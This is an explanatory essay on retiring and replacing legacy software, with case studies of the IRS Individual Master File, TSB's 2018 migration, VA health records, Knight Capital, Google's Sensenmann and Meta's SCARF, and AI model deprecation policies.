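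Microsoft has kept a known error in Excel for about forty years. Excel stores each date as a number, starting with 1 for 1 January 1900, and gives the number 60 to 29 February 1900. That day never existed, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet of the 1980s, contained the error, and Microsoft copied it so that the two programs would number dates the same way.

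Correcting the error now would do more harm than good. Excel stores 1 January 2026 as 46,023. If Microsoft removed the imaginary 29 February 1900 from Excel's calendar without changing existing files, the same number would appear as 2 January. Almost every other date in old spreadsheets would also move one day later. Excel currently gives the wrong day of the week only for dates before 1 March 1900, and it counts one day too many in any interval that crosses the imaginary day.

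Every new spreadsheet program also has to allow for this mistake from the early 1980s. LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, starts its count one day earlier so that its numbers match Excel's from 1 March 1900 onwards. Microsoft's decision is still easy to defend, because few people need dates from the first two months of 1900.

### TLS 1.3 and GREASE

Sometimes the owner of an interface has left room for change, but other people's equipment fails when the change is made. TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. A browser first sends the server the number of the newest TLS version it supports, and the server is supposed to reply with the newest version that both support. An old server should therefore work with a new browser.

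Some servers broke off the connection when they received a version number they did not recognize. Their makers had not noticed because no browser had yet sent a higher number. Browsers worked around this by trying again with an older version, but attackers could exploit the workaround. In the POODLE attack, published in 2014, an attacker could interfere with a connection until the browser fell back to an obsolete version with weak encryption.

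The designers of TLS 1.3 had to avoid this problem and a second one. Firewalls and web filters between the browser and the server also inspect the opening messages, and some blocked any connection whose messages did not look like the version they were built to handle. When Chrome began using a draft of TLS 1.3 in early 2017, many school Chromebooks in Montgomery County, Maryland, could not connect through the schools' web filter, and Google temporarily turned the new version off.

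The designers eventually made TLS 1.3 look like its predecessor. The browser gives its version as 1.2 in the old field and lists the versions it really supports in a new one, which old servers ignore. Both sides can also send a dummy message to make the exchange resemble a TLS 1.2 connection. The standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in August 2018, still includes both measures.

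GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility) is a way to stop new equipment from rejecting values it doesn't recognise. David Benjamin of Google describes it in RFC 8701, published in January 2020. The document reserves values that will never mean anything. A browser picks some at random and adds them to the lists it sends, such as those of TLS versions and encryption methods. A server that follows the rules ignores them and chooses something it recognises.

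If a manufacturer builds a server that rejects unknown values, it will fail the first time somebody tests it with Chrome, which routinely sends such values under a scheme called GREASE. The manufacturer can fix the fault before selling the server. Without GREASE, the fault might stay hidden for ten years, until a new version of TLS introduced a value the server didn't recognize, and by then thousands of customers might own one. Google's planned outages of Chubby work in a similar way.

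GREASE works only if a popular program sends its reserved values, because manufacturers could ignore an obscure browser. It can't repair equipment that is already in use. It also tests only the parts of a message where these randomly chosen values appear, so it would not have revealed every assumption built into web filters about the order and shape of TLS 1.2 messages. A manufacturer could also program its equipment to ignore the reserved values and still reject every other unknown value. RFC 8701 forbids this, but a browser that sends only the reserved values would never detect it.

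## Replacing a whole system

An owner who decides to replace an old system can switch everyone to the new one at once, which engineers call a single or "big bang" cutover, or move the work across in parts over months or years. A single cutover usually goes like this:

1. The team builds and tests the new system while the old one does all the work.
2. It rehearses copying the data, to find errors and see how long the copy takes.
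3. On the chosen day, often at a weekend, it stops the old system from accepting changes.
4. It copies the data and checks the copy.
5. Managers decide whether to go ahead or restart the old system.
6. The team opens the new system to everyone.

The software developer Martin Fowler named the best-known form of gradual replacement in 2004, after the strangler figs he had seen in Australia. A strangler fig sprouts high in another tree, grows down around it and can eventually kill it. The software version works as follows:

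1. The team puts a router in front of the old system. This is a program that receives every request and at first passes them all to the old system.
2. The team picks one function, such as changes of address, and builds a new version of it.
3. It runs both versions on the same requests and compares the results.
4. It sets the router to send that function to the new version, perhaps for a few users at first.
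5. It deletes the old code for that function and starts on another.
6. When no requests reach the old system any more, the team switches it off.

Gradual replacement limits the damage from a fault. Suppose a bank with five million customers builds a new system with a fault that affects one customer in 1,000. Moving everyone at once would expose 5,000 people to it on the first day. If the bank moved 50,000 customers first, the fault would affect about 50, and the bank could fix it before moving anyone else. But a fault that affects one customer in 100,000 has about a 61 percent chance of missing everyone in the first group, and a system that works well for 50,000 people may still fail under the load of five million.

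A single cutover is shorter, and the team doesn't have to build a router or keep two sets of records in sync. It may also be the only practical choice if the parts of the old system are too interwoven to separate.

### Parallel runs, data and rollback

In a parallel run, the old and new systems process the same inputs, and the team compares their outputs before switching. Only one system's results take effect during the run. In the earlier pension example, the agency would have to stop the new program from sending payments, or every pensioner would get paid twice.

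Running the old and new systems in parallel on real inputs tests them on odd cases that nobody would have thought to test, but only those that come up during the run. Parallel runs suit some systems better than others. A payroll program reads and writes files, so a team can easily give the same files to both the old and new programs. Running two hospital record systems in parallel might require doctors to enter everything twice.

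Moving the data is a separate job with its own errors. The new system may reject a birth date that a clerk entered as 1 January 1900 because nobody knew the real one. Teams usually check a copy by counting records and adding up balances, but both figures would still be right if the copying program swapped two customers' balances, so somebody also has to compare individual records. Time for this is short. A bank that closes its systems from 6 p.m. on Friday to 6 a.m. on Monday has 60 hours, so if copying takes 50, ten are left for checking.

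Rollback means returning to the old system after a failed switch. It is easy until the new system accepts its first real transaction. After that, the old records are out of date, and an owner who goes back must either enter the new transactions into the old system or lose them. A careful team therefore copies each new transaction back to the old system for some weeks, which costs money and can introduce errors.

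### The cost of running two systems

A gradual replacement that stops halfway can leave the owner worse off than before. Suppose an old system costs $10 million a year. Computers and specialists that the owner needs as long as any part of the system is running account for $7 million, and the other $3 million falls as functions move away. The complete new system will cost $4 million a year. After 80 percent of the work has moved, the old system still costs $7.6 million and the new one costs $3.2 million, for a total of $10.8 million, which is more than the owner paid at the start. Nearly all the savings come when the last function moves, and teams tend to leave the hardest functions until last.

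The Department of Education missed its dates for retiring two old student-aid systems, and GAO cites an estimate that keeping one of them running longer than planned would cost at least $26.5 million. By December 2023 the IRS had identified 107 old systems for retirement but had no specific plan for switching off 105 of them.

### The Individual Master File

The IRS has been trying since 2000 to replace its Individual Master File (IMF), the authoritative record of individual taxpayers' accounts. Almost every other IRS system depends directly or indirectly on the IMF's output.

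The Individual Master File (IMF) of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) dates from the early 1960s, when the agency bought its first computer, an IBM 7074. Once a week, aircraft carried tapes from service centres around the country to Martinsburg, West Virginia, where 600 clerks punched 50 million cards a year, according to Sieger's *Modernizing tax processing systems* (2022). Sieger was then the agency's chief information officer. The IMF still works in batches, although the IRS now runs it daily instead of weekly.

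The first replacement, the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), took over gradually, one type of taxpayer at a time. It began processing the simplest returns in 2004 and handled about 40 million in 2009, less than a third of the total. Each new group of taxpayers brought more complicated rules. The account of a taxpayer whose affairs became too complicated for CADE had to go back to the IMF, so the agency had to maintain both systems and move accounts between them. The agency abandoned CADE in 2009, as the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* recounts.

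The second programme, CADE 2, began the same year and divided the work by function instead. It was also slow, and the date for replacing selected IMF functions slipped from 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). By September 2024 the IRS had spent $2 billion on modernising the IMF and planned to finish in fiscal year 2028.

#### Translating the core

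In 2016 the IRS started a project to translate the two most complex IMF programs from assembly language into Java. These programs post transactions to each account, settle the balance, and determine whether to send a refund or a notice. The old code needs two programs because it can handle only one part of an account at a time. Java can hold a whole account in memory, so the IRS (2024) expects to be able to merge them eventually. It kept them separate for the time being, which probably made testing easier because the team could compare each new program with the old one it replaced.

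By July 2022 the IRS had converted more than 90 percent of the core code to Java. The hard part was establishing that the Java did the same thing as the original, because the code had over 6,000 logical paths, and Sieger noted that the agency used some of them only once every ten years.

The team ran both versions on large sets of past data and sorted the differences into three groups. Some came from faults in the Java, and others from faults or inconsistencies in the IMF itself. The team decided to leave the rest alone, provided that further tests showed no harm to other systems. The Java was too slow at first, taking 4.6 hours against a limit of three, but it met the limit after the team ran it on four sections of the mainframe instead of two.

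The agency had required 38 defect-free processing cycles before it would start a parallel run on live data. In September 2023 the team reported that it could not meet this condition by the planned start in April 2024. In November the chief information officer approved starting in April anyway and fixing as many defects as possible along the way. A month later the agency closed the risk in its risk register, so it no longer appeared in the agency's reports to Congress. The agency's inspector general, TIGTA, objected to this in *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024).

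A more serious weakness of the new approach was that the new programs would have faced their first peak filing season only after taking over. The parallel run was to last from April to December 2024, with the switch in January 2025. The team's own briefing listed this weakness among its concerns and warned that the IRS would have to keep the IMF ready as a fallback.

#### The postponement

In September 2024 the IRS put off the switch until the following summer. An official told Nextgov/FCW that the old and new outputs matched 99 percent of the time, and that the agency wanted another filing season to find unusual cases (*IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season*, 2024). Danny Werfel, then the commissioner, also feared that a failed launch would draw staff away from the agency's other modernisation projects.

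If the 99 percent match refers to taxpayers' accounts, about 1.6 million of the roughly 163 million accounts didn't match. Some of those differences may have been harmless, and in some the Java code may have been right. A longer run also couldn't cover every path through the code. A 15-month run has only about a 12.5 percent chance of including a path that comes up once every ten years, so the team would still have to test such paths with past or invented cases.

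Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* reported the IRS's own estimate that a six-month delay could cost it up to $70 million. Under the earlier decision rule, a $70 million delay would make sense if a failure in filing season would cost $1 billion and the extra testing cut the chance of one by more than seven percentage points. The IRS pays out more than $640 billion in refunds a year, so a $1 billion loss is plausible.

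#### What has happened since

In March 2025, months before the new date, the agency paused its modernisation programmes and disbanded the office that coordinated them. By June about 2,000 technology employees had left. Two employees still expected the new engine to go live in July, according to Government Executive's *Job cuts could throw a wrench in the IRS's plan to modernize*, but one warned that it might be hard to maintain because a key supplier's contract was ending.

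The switch seems to have worked. The IRS's *Capital Investment Plan* reports that the two Java programs have run consistently in production since mid-2025. The 2026 filing season gives some support to the agency's own account. The IRS processed about 139 million individual returns, most of them automatically and without trouble, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*. A serious fault in the programs that settle every account would probably have been obvious by then.

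The IMF is still running. The IRS has put into production Java versions of several steps that prepare transactions before the core programs post them, and it aims to finish that work in 2026 and 2027. It has not started on the steps that finalise accounts. A later stage of the programme is meant to replace batch processing with real-time processing, according to TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025).

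In January 2026 the IRS dropped a plan to overhaul much of its old mainframe technology and chose to link dozens of separate data systems instead, Bogage reported in *IRS chief reorganizes tax agency days before filing season*. The agency's investment plan, which lists work completed as late as March 2026, still includes translating more of the Individual Master File (IMF). If the money or the staff run out, the IRS will have a tax system partly in Java and partly in assembly language, and it will need people who understand both. Java programmers are easier to hire, but a new recruit who can read the code still lacks what Naur calls the theory of the program.

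### TSB's migration in 2018

The British bank TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2013 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems for a fee. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and decided to move it to a new platform based on Sabadell's own. SABIS, Sabadell's technology company, built the platform and was to run it.

TSB planned to switch in November 2017. In September it postponed the move to early 2018, although parts of the work were up to seven months behind. After the failure, TSB's board hired the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. In its review, published in November 2019, the firm criticised the board for not asking why a delay of about four months would be enough. It also criticised the decision to move almost all customers at once onto a new platform.

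TSB did a good deal of testing. It rehearsed the data migration, and some employees used accounts on the new platform before customers did. But the platform was to run from two data centres sharing the work, and the load tests covered only one. IBM, which TSB called in after the failure, found no evidence that the bank had applied rigorous criteria to decide whether the platform was ready.

TSB made the switch over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the bank's two regulators, the data moved successfully but the platform immediately began to fail. Customers had trouble with online, mobile, telephone and branch banking, and some saw other people's account details. Up to 1.9 million people were locked out of their accounts, according to press reports. Fraudsters took advantage of the confusion. TSB did not return to normal until December.

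| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customers at the time | 5.2 million |
| Complaints by April 2019 | 225,492 |
| Compensation to customers | £32.7 million |
| TSB's total costs from the failure in 2018, including compensation and fraud losses | £330.2 million |
| Regulators' fines in December 2022 | £48.65 million |

The costs in 2018 alone came to £63.50 per customer, and about 80,000 customers moved their accounts to other banks that year. The regulators found TSB had failed to plan the migration properly and to manage the risks of relying on SABIS, which in turn relied on dozens of other suppliers. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised SABIS adequately.

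A successful copy of the data and a pilot with a few employees could not show whether the platform would cope with millions of customers. TSB could have learned more by moving customers in larger and larger groups, but it would have had to run accounts on two platforms for months, one of them owned by a competitor.

### Veterans' health records

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise VistA, the health records system that its staff began writing in the late 1970s. VistA is difficult to replace partly because hospitals adapted it to their own needs, which left the department with about 130 versions.

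| Attempt | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HealtheVet, 2001 | Rebuild VistA with newer technology | Stopped in 2010 |
| Integrated record, 2011 | Build a shared system with the Department of Defense | Stopped in 2013, after the departments had spent about $564 million |
| VistA Evolution, 2013 | Improve VistA | Gave way to a commercial system |
| Electronic Health Record Modernization, 2017 | Buy the commercial system that the Department of Defense was adopting | Under way |

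The department abandoned the first three because of concerns about planning, high costs and slow delivery, according to GAO. For the fourth, it signed a ten-year contract worth up to $10 billion in 2018 with Cerner, a health software company that Oracle later bought. In 2022, the Institute for Defense Analyses estimated the full cost at about $50 billion over 28 years.

The department is moving its medical centres to the new system one at a time, and began with Spokane, Washington, in October 2020. This limits a failure to one place, but the staff at each hospital still have to switch all at once. In Spokane, when the new system could not match a doctor's order to a destination, it put the order in a queue that staff did not know about. The department's inspector general reported in 2022 that more than 11,000 orders for tests, referrals and other care had gone into the queue, and that reviewers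 had found 149 cases of harm to patients.

By then the department had begun using the system at more hospitals. It stopped the rollout in April 2023, after five hospitals, because veterans and clinicians reported that the system was not meeting their expectations. A sixth hospital, which the department shares with the Department of Defense, began using it in March 2024. As of April 2025 the department had fully implemented only one of GAO's 18 recommendations on the programme, and users at the first five hospitals were still generally dissatisfied, although less so than before.

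In December 2024 the department announced that it would resume the rollout at four hospitals in 2026, and in March 2025 it raised that number to 13. It hoped to finish as early as 2031. With about 170 medical centres in all, it would have to convert about 30 a year from 2027, compared with six in the programme's first seven years. VistA has to keep running at every centre that hasn't yet switched.

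### The New York Times's delivery system

The three federal replacements completed since 2019 would be useful examples of success, but GAO withholds their names and describes them only in general terms. *The New York Times* has allowed a fuller account of how it replaced the system that manages home delivery of the newspaper. Amazon Web Services, which now hosts the system, published the account on its blog.

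The Times had used the system since 1979 to handle subscribers' accounts, prices and bills. It had grown to more than two million lines of COBOL, ran about 600 batch jobs and sent about 3,500 files a day to other systems and organisations. Between 2006 and 2009 the Times tried to rewrite it by hand and failed.

In its next attempt, the newspaper kept what the system did and changed the programming language. It hired Modern Systems, whose tools translated the COBOL into Java automatically, using fixed rules rather than the AI models that engineers now use. Automatic translation has an advantage over rewriting by hand, because a team can run it again after somebody changes the original code. The thousands of daily files also gave the team plenty of outputs to compare.

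The Times launched the Java version on its own computers in August 2017 and moved it to Amazon's in March 2018. Separating the two moves made faults easier to trace, since a problem that appeared in August could not come from Amazon's computers. However, translating COBOL directly into Java often produces "JOBOL", Java code that keeps COBOL's structure and is hard to maintain.

This account comes partly from the companies that sold the Times the translation and hosting, and regulators investigated TSB's project but not this one. The account is good evidence that the newspaper left its mainframe, but weaker evidence that subscribers noticed no problems.

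### What differed between the cases

The choice between a single cutover and a gradual replacement does not explain these results. The IRS abandoned CADE, a gradual replacement, and Veterans Affairs, which also moved gradually, had to stop after five hospitals. The Times changed the language of a whole system at once and succeeded, while TSB moved nearly all its customers at once and failed. Postponing is not enough either. The IRS and TSB both postponed, but the IRS used the time to run the new programs alongside the old ones through a filing season, whereas TSB never tested its two data centres together under a full load.

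A more promising explanation is that the IRS and the Times tried to reproduce what the old system did. Any difference in the outputs was therefore a possible fault that the team could investigate before the switch. TSB and Veterans Affairs moved to products based on systems that other organisations used. Their new systems were supposed to behave differently, so they were harder to check by comparing them with the old ones.

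But the cases differ in other ways that could matter just as much. The IRS and the Times replaced batch programs, which are easy to run in parallel, while TSB and Veterans Affairs had thousands or millions of people using their systems directly. TSB depended on a competitor's computers and had a commercial reason to leave quickly. Veterans Affairs was asking doctors to change how they worked. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of these circumstances.

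Even without such differences, a few cases can easily mislead. Suppose one method succeeds 70 percent of the time and another 50 percent. If somebody studies two projects that used each method, the better method has a 53 percent chance of doing no better than the other.

The available accounts are also uneven, because investigators who know a project failed will look for mistakes and usually find some. Successful projects may have made many of the same mistakes, but their owners have little reason to publish them. GAO's list of 65 systems would be a better place to look for causes, since it includes finished and unfinished projects that agencies named before anyone knew how they would turn out. Somebody would first have to record how each agency switched, how long it ran the old and new systems in parallel, and whether it could have gone back to the old one.

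## Switching off services that nobody owns

An orphaned service is a running service or published package that nobody maintains or is responsible for. The agencies and companies that replaced whole systems, by contrast, knew who was responsible for the old one.

Services usually lose their owners through ordinary events. A programmer sets up a server for a six-month trial and moves to another team when the trial ends. Two departments merge, and each assumes the other is looking after a shared database. A project closes and its staff leave, but the programs they installed keep running because nobody has shut them down.

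Suppose a company has 1,000 servers that nobody owns, each costing $3,000 a year. Two percent of them support something important, and switching off one of those would do $50,000 of damage. Switching them all off would save $3 million a year and cause 20 failures costing $1 million in total, so the company would recover the cost in four months. But the savings go to a central budget, so the engineer who switches the servers off gets nothing from them. Nobody will blame her for leaving a server running, but everyone will know if she causes one of the 20 failures.

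The 20 important servers need a new owner, or somebody has to move whatever depends on them elsewhere. Nothing depends on the other 980, which keep running only because nobody can be sure of that. The person who could have identified the important ones has usually left, and no manager has set aside time for searching logs or arranging a trial outage.

### Idle servers

Koomey and Taylor (2017), in *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, measured how many company servers do nothing useful, using data from TSO Logic, whose software monitors servers. They called a server comatose if it showed no network, user, connection, memory or processor activity for at least six months. They also counted comatose virtual machines. A virtual machine is a program that imitates a separate computer, so that several can share one physical server.

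| Sample | Share comatose |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 servers at five sites, 2014 | 30% |
| Servers at seven other sites, 2015 | 23% |
| Both samples combined | 25% |
| Virtual machines, 2015 | About 30% |

Four of the five original sites supplied data again in 2015. Their share of comatose servers had fallen from 34 percent to 8 percent, which Koomey and Taylor attribute to managers acting once they saw how much money the servers were wasting. If so, most of those servers had stayed on through ignorance or caution rather than need. But data from four sites with no comparison group can't prove this, and they do not report whether switching the servers off broke anything.

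Like a short access log, six months of monitoring can miss an annual job. If 10 percent of the servers suspected of being unused supported such a job and the rest supported nothing, about 5 percent of those still showing no activity after six months would be needed. Koomey and Taylor describe the six months as 5,760 intervals of 15 minutes, which is only 60 days, so either that number is a mistake or the software monitored the servers for less time than they say.

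*The Case of the Zombie Servers*, by the American environmental group NRDC, applied the 2014 result to the whole country and concluded that as many as 3.6 million of 12 million business servers were comatose. Five sites that weren't chosen at random are a weak basis for a national estimate. ENERGY STAR's *Identify and Remove Unused Servers*, a US government guide, also cites the 30 percent figure but warns that estimates vary. The data are more than ten years old, so they are weak evidence of how many servers are idle now, but they do show that idle servers can be common in companies that aren't looking for them. These servers also probably lack recent security fixes, so they may be easier to break into than servers in use.

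### Abandoned packages

Unowned software that many other programs depend on is easier to study in open source, because anyone can see which public projects use a package. Maintainers are often volunteers who stop when they change jobs, lose interest or start a family. *We Feel Like We're Winging It* (Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu, 2023) cites earlier research on popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The original maintainers had abandoned 16 percent of the projects, and in 59 percent of those cases nobody took over.

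Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, examined 28,100 npm packages that had at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. They counted a package as abandoned in either of two situations:

- Its maintainers said so, for example by marking its GitHub page as archived or writing "no longer maintained" near the top of its description.
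- Its contributors had been active at least ten times a year for two years or more, and then did nothing at all for two years.

By this definition, 4,108 packages, or 15 percent, were abandoned during the six years. The true share is probably higher. The test for silent abandonment needs two years of data before and after the abandonment, so it could detect only cases from the middle two years.

The team estimated that about 78,000 active GitHub projects depended directly on one of these packages when its maintainers left, an average of only 19 per package. In a sample of 2,288 of these projects, 419 (18 percent) had removed the package by September 2023, after an average of 13.5 months. By comparison, 44 percent of projects that needed to install a security fix by hand did so, after an average of 8.5 months.

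Keeping an abandoned package is sometimes reasonable, because it doesn't stop working when its maintainer leaves. Problems come later, when somebody finds a security hole or the software around it changes. Some of the projects that kept a package also became inactive before the study ended, so they may never have had a reason to remove it.

Projects that depended on an abandoned package removed it faster if its maintainers had announced that they were leaving. At any given time, a project was 1.58 times as likely to remove such a package as one abandoned without notice (95 percent confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). This may overstate the effect of the announcement, because the team measured time from different starting points. For packages abandoned without notice, it counted from the last change to the code, when nobody could yet know it was the last. For the others, it counted from the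 announcement, which might have come long after work had stopped. A notice takes the departing maintainer a few minutes, so it is worth posting even if the effect is much smaller.

#### Waiting for somebody else

The 33 developers in the 2023 interviews usually dealt with an abandoned package by switching to another, copying its code into their own project or looking for a new maintainer. Many felt they had to work out alone what to do. One of them could have helped the rest by writing a guide to replacing the package, but each had other work to do. Miller and colleagues recognised this as the volunteer's dilemma from game theory, in which everyone wants a job done and hopes somebody else will do it.

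Suppose a guide would save each project $2,000 but cost whoever wrote it $1,000, and the projects can't consult each other. In the standard solution, each of *n* projects waits with a probability *q* that makes writing and waiting equally attractive:

2,000 × qⁿ⁻¹ = 1,000

The chance that nobody writes the guide is qⁿ, where n is the number of projects and q is the chance that any one of them doesn't write it. With two projects, the chance that nobody writes it is 25 percent, and with 19 it is about 48 percent. Adding projects that would benefit makes it less likely that anybody writes the guide, which may be why widely used packages can stay orphaned.

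In *Designing Abandabot*, maintainers told Miller, He and colleagues that whether an abandoned package deserves attention depends on how deeply their project uses it, whether there is an alternative, how important its function is, and whether outside changes will force them to act. The team built an AI tool that uses these factors to predict which abandoned packages matter to a project, and tested it with 124 maintainers. *Supporting the Sustainable Use of Open Source Software* (Miller, 2026) reports that the tool predicted this better than a language model that did not use the factors.

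Finding a new owner can also be risky. In November 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package, unknowingly handed it to a malicious programmer who added code to steal cryptocurrency, according to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024). Users who would have been fairly safe with the old, unmaintained version could receive the malicious code as an ordinary update. The paper recommends that volunteer organisations look after abandoned packages, which would at least make somebody responsible for checking who takes over.

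### Knight Capital

Code can also end up without an owner inside a program that has one. Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router sent customers' orders to exchanges, often split into several smaller orders. The router contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later described what happened in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

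Power Peg used a counter to track when it had filled a customer's order and should stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled, but this did no harm as long as nobody used it.

In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

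The programme began on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The messages were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had filled the customers' orders.

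Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so the flag now started it there as well. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares, and Knight lost over $460 million. According to *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, NYU's record of the case, Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying most of the findings.

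Leaving the old code alone would not have been safe, even though the failure happened while Knight was replacing it. The code had been dangerous since 2005, and reusing its flag gave ordinary orders a way to start it. If Knight had deleted Power Peg from every server in 2003, the flag would have had nothing to start. The SEC also found that a second person checking the servers could have caught the mistake. Knight is an extreme case and can't show how often unused code causes harm, but it shows that such code can stay in place for nine years before the harm becomes visible.

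### Automated removal at Google and Meta

An organisation can make removal more attractive by giving the job to people who want the old system gone. *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, argues that such a team adds less work than it seems to, because without one every other team would have to do part of the job. Google and Meta have also automated much of the removal, so engineers no longer have to find dead code and volunteer to delete it.

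Google's tool is called Sensenmann, after the German figure of Death. Norman (2023) describes how it works:

1. Each internal program records the date and its own name in a log whenever it runs.
2. Sensenmann marks programs that have run recently, and all the code they depend on, as live.
3. It looks for code that no live program needs and prepares a change that would delete it.
4. An engineer reviews the change and accepts or rejects it.

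Automated tests complicate the second step. Google's computers keep testing a library after the last real program has stopped using it, so test runs would make every tested library look live. Sensenmann therefore treats a library and its tests as one unit and ignores the test runs. It also has a list of exceptions, such as example code that nobody is meant to run.

By 2023 Sensenmann was submitting more than 1,000 deletions a week and had removed nearly 5 percent of Google's C++ code. Norman reports an estimate that its maintenance savings have been tens of times its cost. Even so, engineers' comments were more often negative than positive, and some needed reassurance that they could restore deleted code.

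Meta's system, SCARF, also deletes stored data, which is harder to restore than code. According to Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023), it looks for types of data that no code mentions and no live service reads. It notifies the responsible team and, after a waiting period, blocks all access to the data, so that anything that still needs the data fails while Meta can still undo the block. If nobody objects, SCARF deletes the data without waiting for approval, whereas most orphaned services keep running if nobody acts.

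An engineer usually reviews each code deletion that SCARF proposes, but in some programming languages Meta trusts the analysis enough to skip the review. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) acknowledges that some wrong deletions have reached its live services, typically because a program called the code in a way the analysis had missed. SCARF therefore also searches for the names of code and data as plain text and keeps anything it finds mentioned. This prevents some accidents but also keeps some unused code and data. For example, an old debugging script that nobody runs can block the deletion of the data it mentions.

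Neither company says what fraction of its deletions were wrong. Meta's published totals are also inconsistent. Meta gives more than 100 million lines of code over five years, while *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023), the summary of a conference paper, gives 104 million in the last year. Shackleton reports one year's data deletions next to five years' code deletions, so the summary may have merged the two periods.

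These methods require access to nearly all the code and logs of nearly all its use, which few organisations have. They can also miss code like Power Peg. Sensenmann's logs record which programs run but not which parts of them, and Power Peg was part of a router that Knight ran every trading day. SCARF examines smaller pieces of code and might have found Power Peg, but only if Knight had also logged how often anyone set the flag.

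### AI agents without an owner

None of these measurements covers AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out a series of steps, such as reading e-mails and issuing refunds. An agent can lose its owner like any other service. An agent that works through an employee's account will probably stop when the company closes that account, but one with its own credentials (the passwords or keys that let it into other systems) can keep working after the employee leaves.

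Tests for idleness would often miss such an agent. An agent that checks a departed manager's mailbox every hour uses the network and the processor, so Koomey and Taylor would not have counted its server as comatose, and a log like Google's would show it as live. Somebody has to find out whether anyone uses what the agent produces. Leaving it running may also be riskier than leaving an idle server running, because it could go on issuing refunds under a policy the company has since changed, and an attacker who took it over would gain all its access.

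A company could give each agent credentials that expire every few months unless a named person renews them. An agent with no owner would then stop on its own, much as Meta automatically deletes unused data. This would also stop ownerless agents that people still rely on, so the company should suspend an agent before deleting anything and be ready to restart it if people complain.

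## Retiring an AI model that applications and people rely on

An organisation that runs old software on its own computers can usually keep using it after the supplier stops supporting it. Customers of a hosted AI model can't, because the model runs on the provider's computers and they never have a copy. Their programs send requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), and after the shutdown date those requests normally return an error.

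The provider also chooses when to retire a model. Doing so saves it money, and its customers pay for the move, so it has much less reason to delay than the owner of a system like System 3. Anthropic explains in *Model deprecations* that it retires models to free capacity for new ones.

### How much notice providers give

The three largest American providers publish different terms:

| Provider | Usual minimum notice | Shorter notice | After the date |
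|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Three months for specialised versions and image models, as little as two weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None stated | Requests fail |
| Google | None stated, but it publishes an earliest possible date | Two weeks for previews | Requests fail or go to a newer model |

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models on shorter notice for safety or legal compliance. It may also sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice. These appear to be generally available models, which should get six months' notice, and OpenAI does not explain the difference in its schedule. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that the shutdown comes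 "without required notice".

Anthropic now gives customers less notice before retiring a model. An older version of its terms, *Model Deprecations* from about late 2024, set a minimum of six months' notice for most models and guaranteed that each new model would stay available for at least a year. Customers of Claude 2 got 181 days' notice in 2025, while customers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 61 days in autumn 2026. Anthropic still publishes a date before which it will not retire each current model. These terms cover only the platforms Anthropic operates, and Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host.

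Google's retirement dates are harder to plan around because Google changes them. In August 2025, Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* listed 17 June 2026 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers later complained, in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, that Google had closed the model to new users before an official date of 16 October, and one noticed that Google had then removed the date. On 2 November, Google announced that it would redirect requests for the model to newer models from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

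Rerouting keeps programs running, but TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) warns that the answers, speed and cost will change. Suppose a program asks a model whether each e-mail is urgent and looks for the exact reply "urgent". If the new model answers "Urgent." instead, the capital letter and full stop may cause the program to treat every e-mail as not urgent. This is another example of Hyrum's law, and it is harder to notice than a failure that produces an error message.

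### Preserved weights and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models in significant internal use, for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*).

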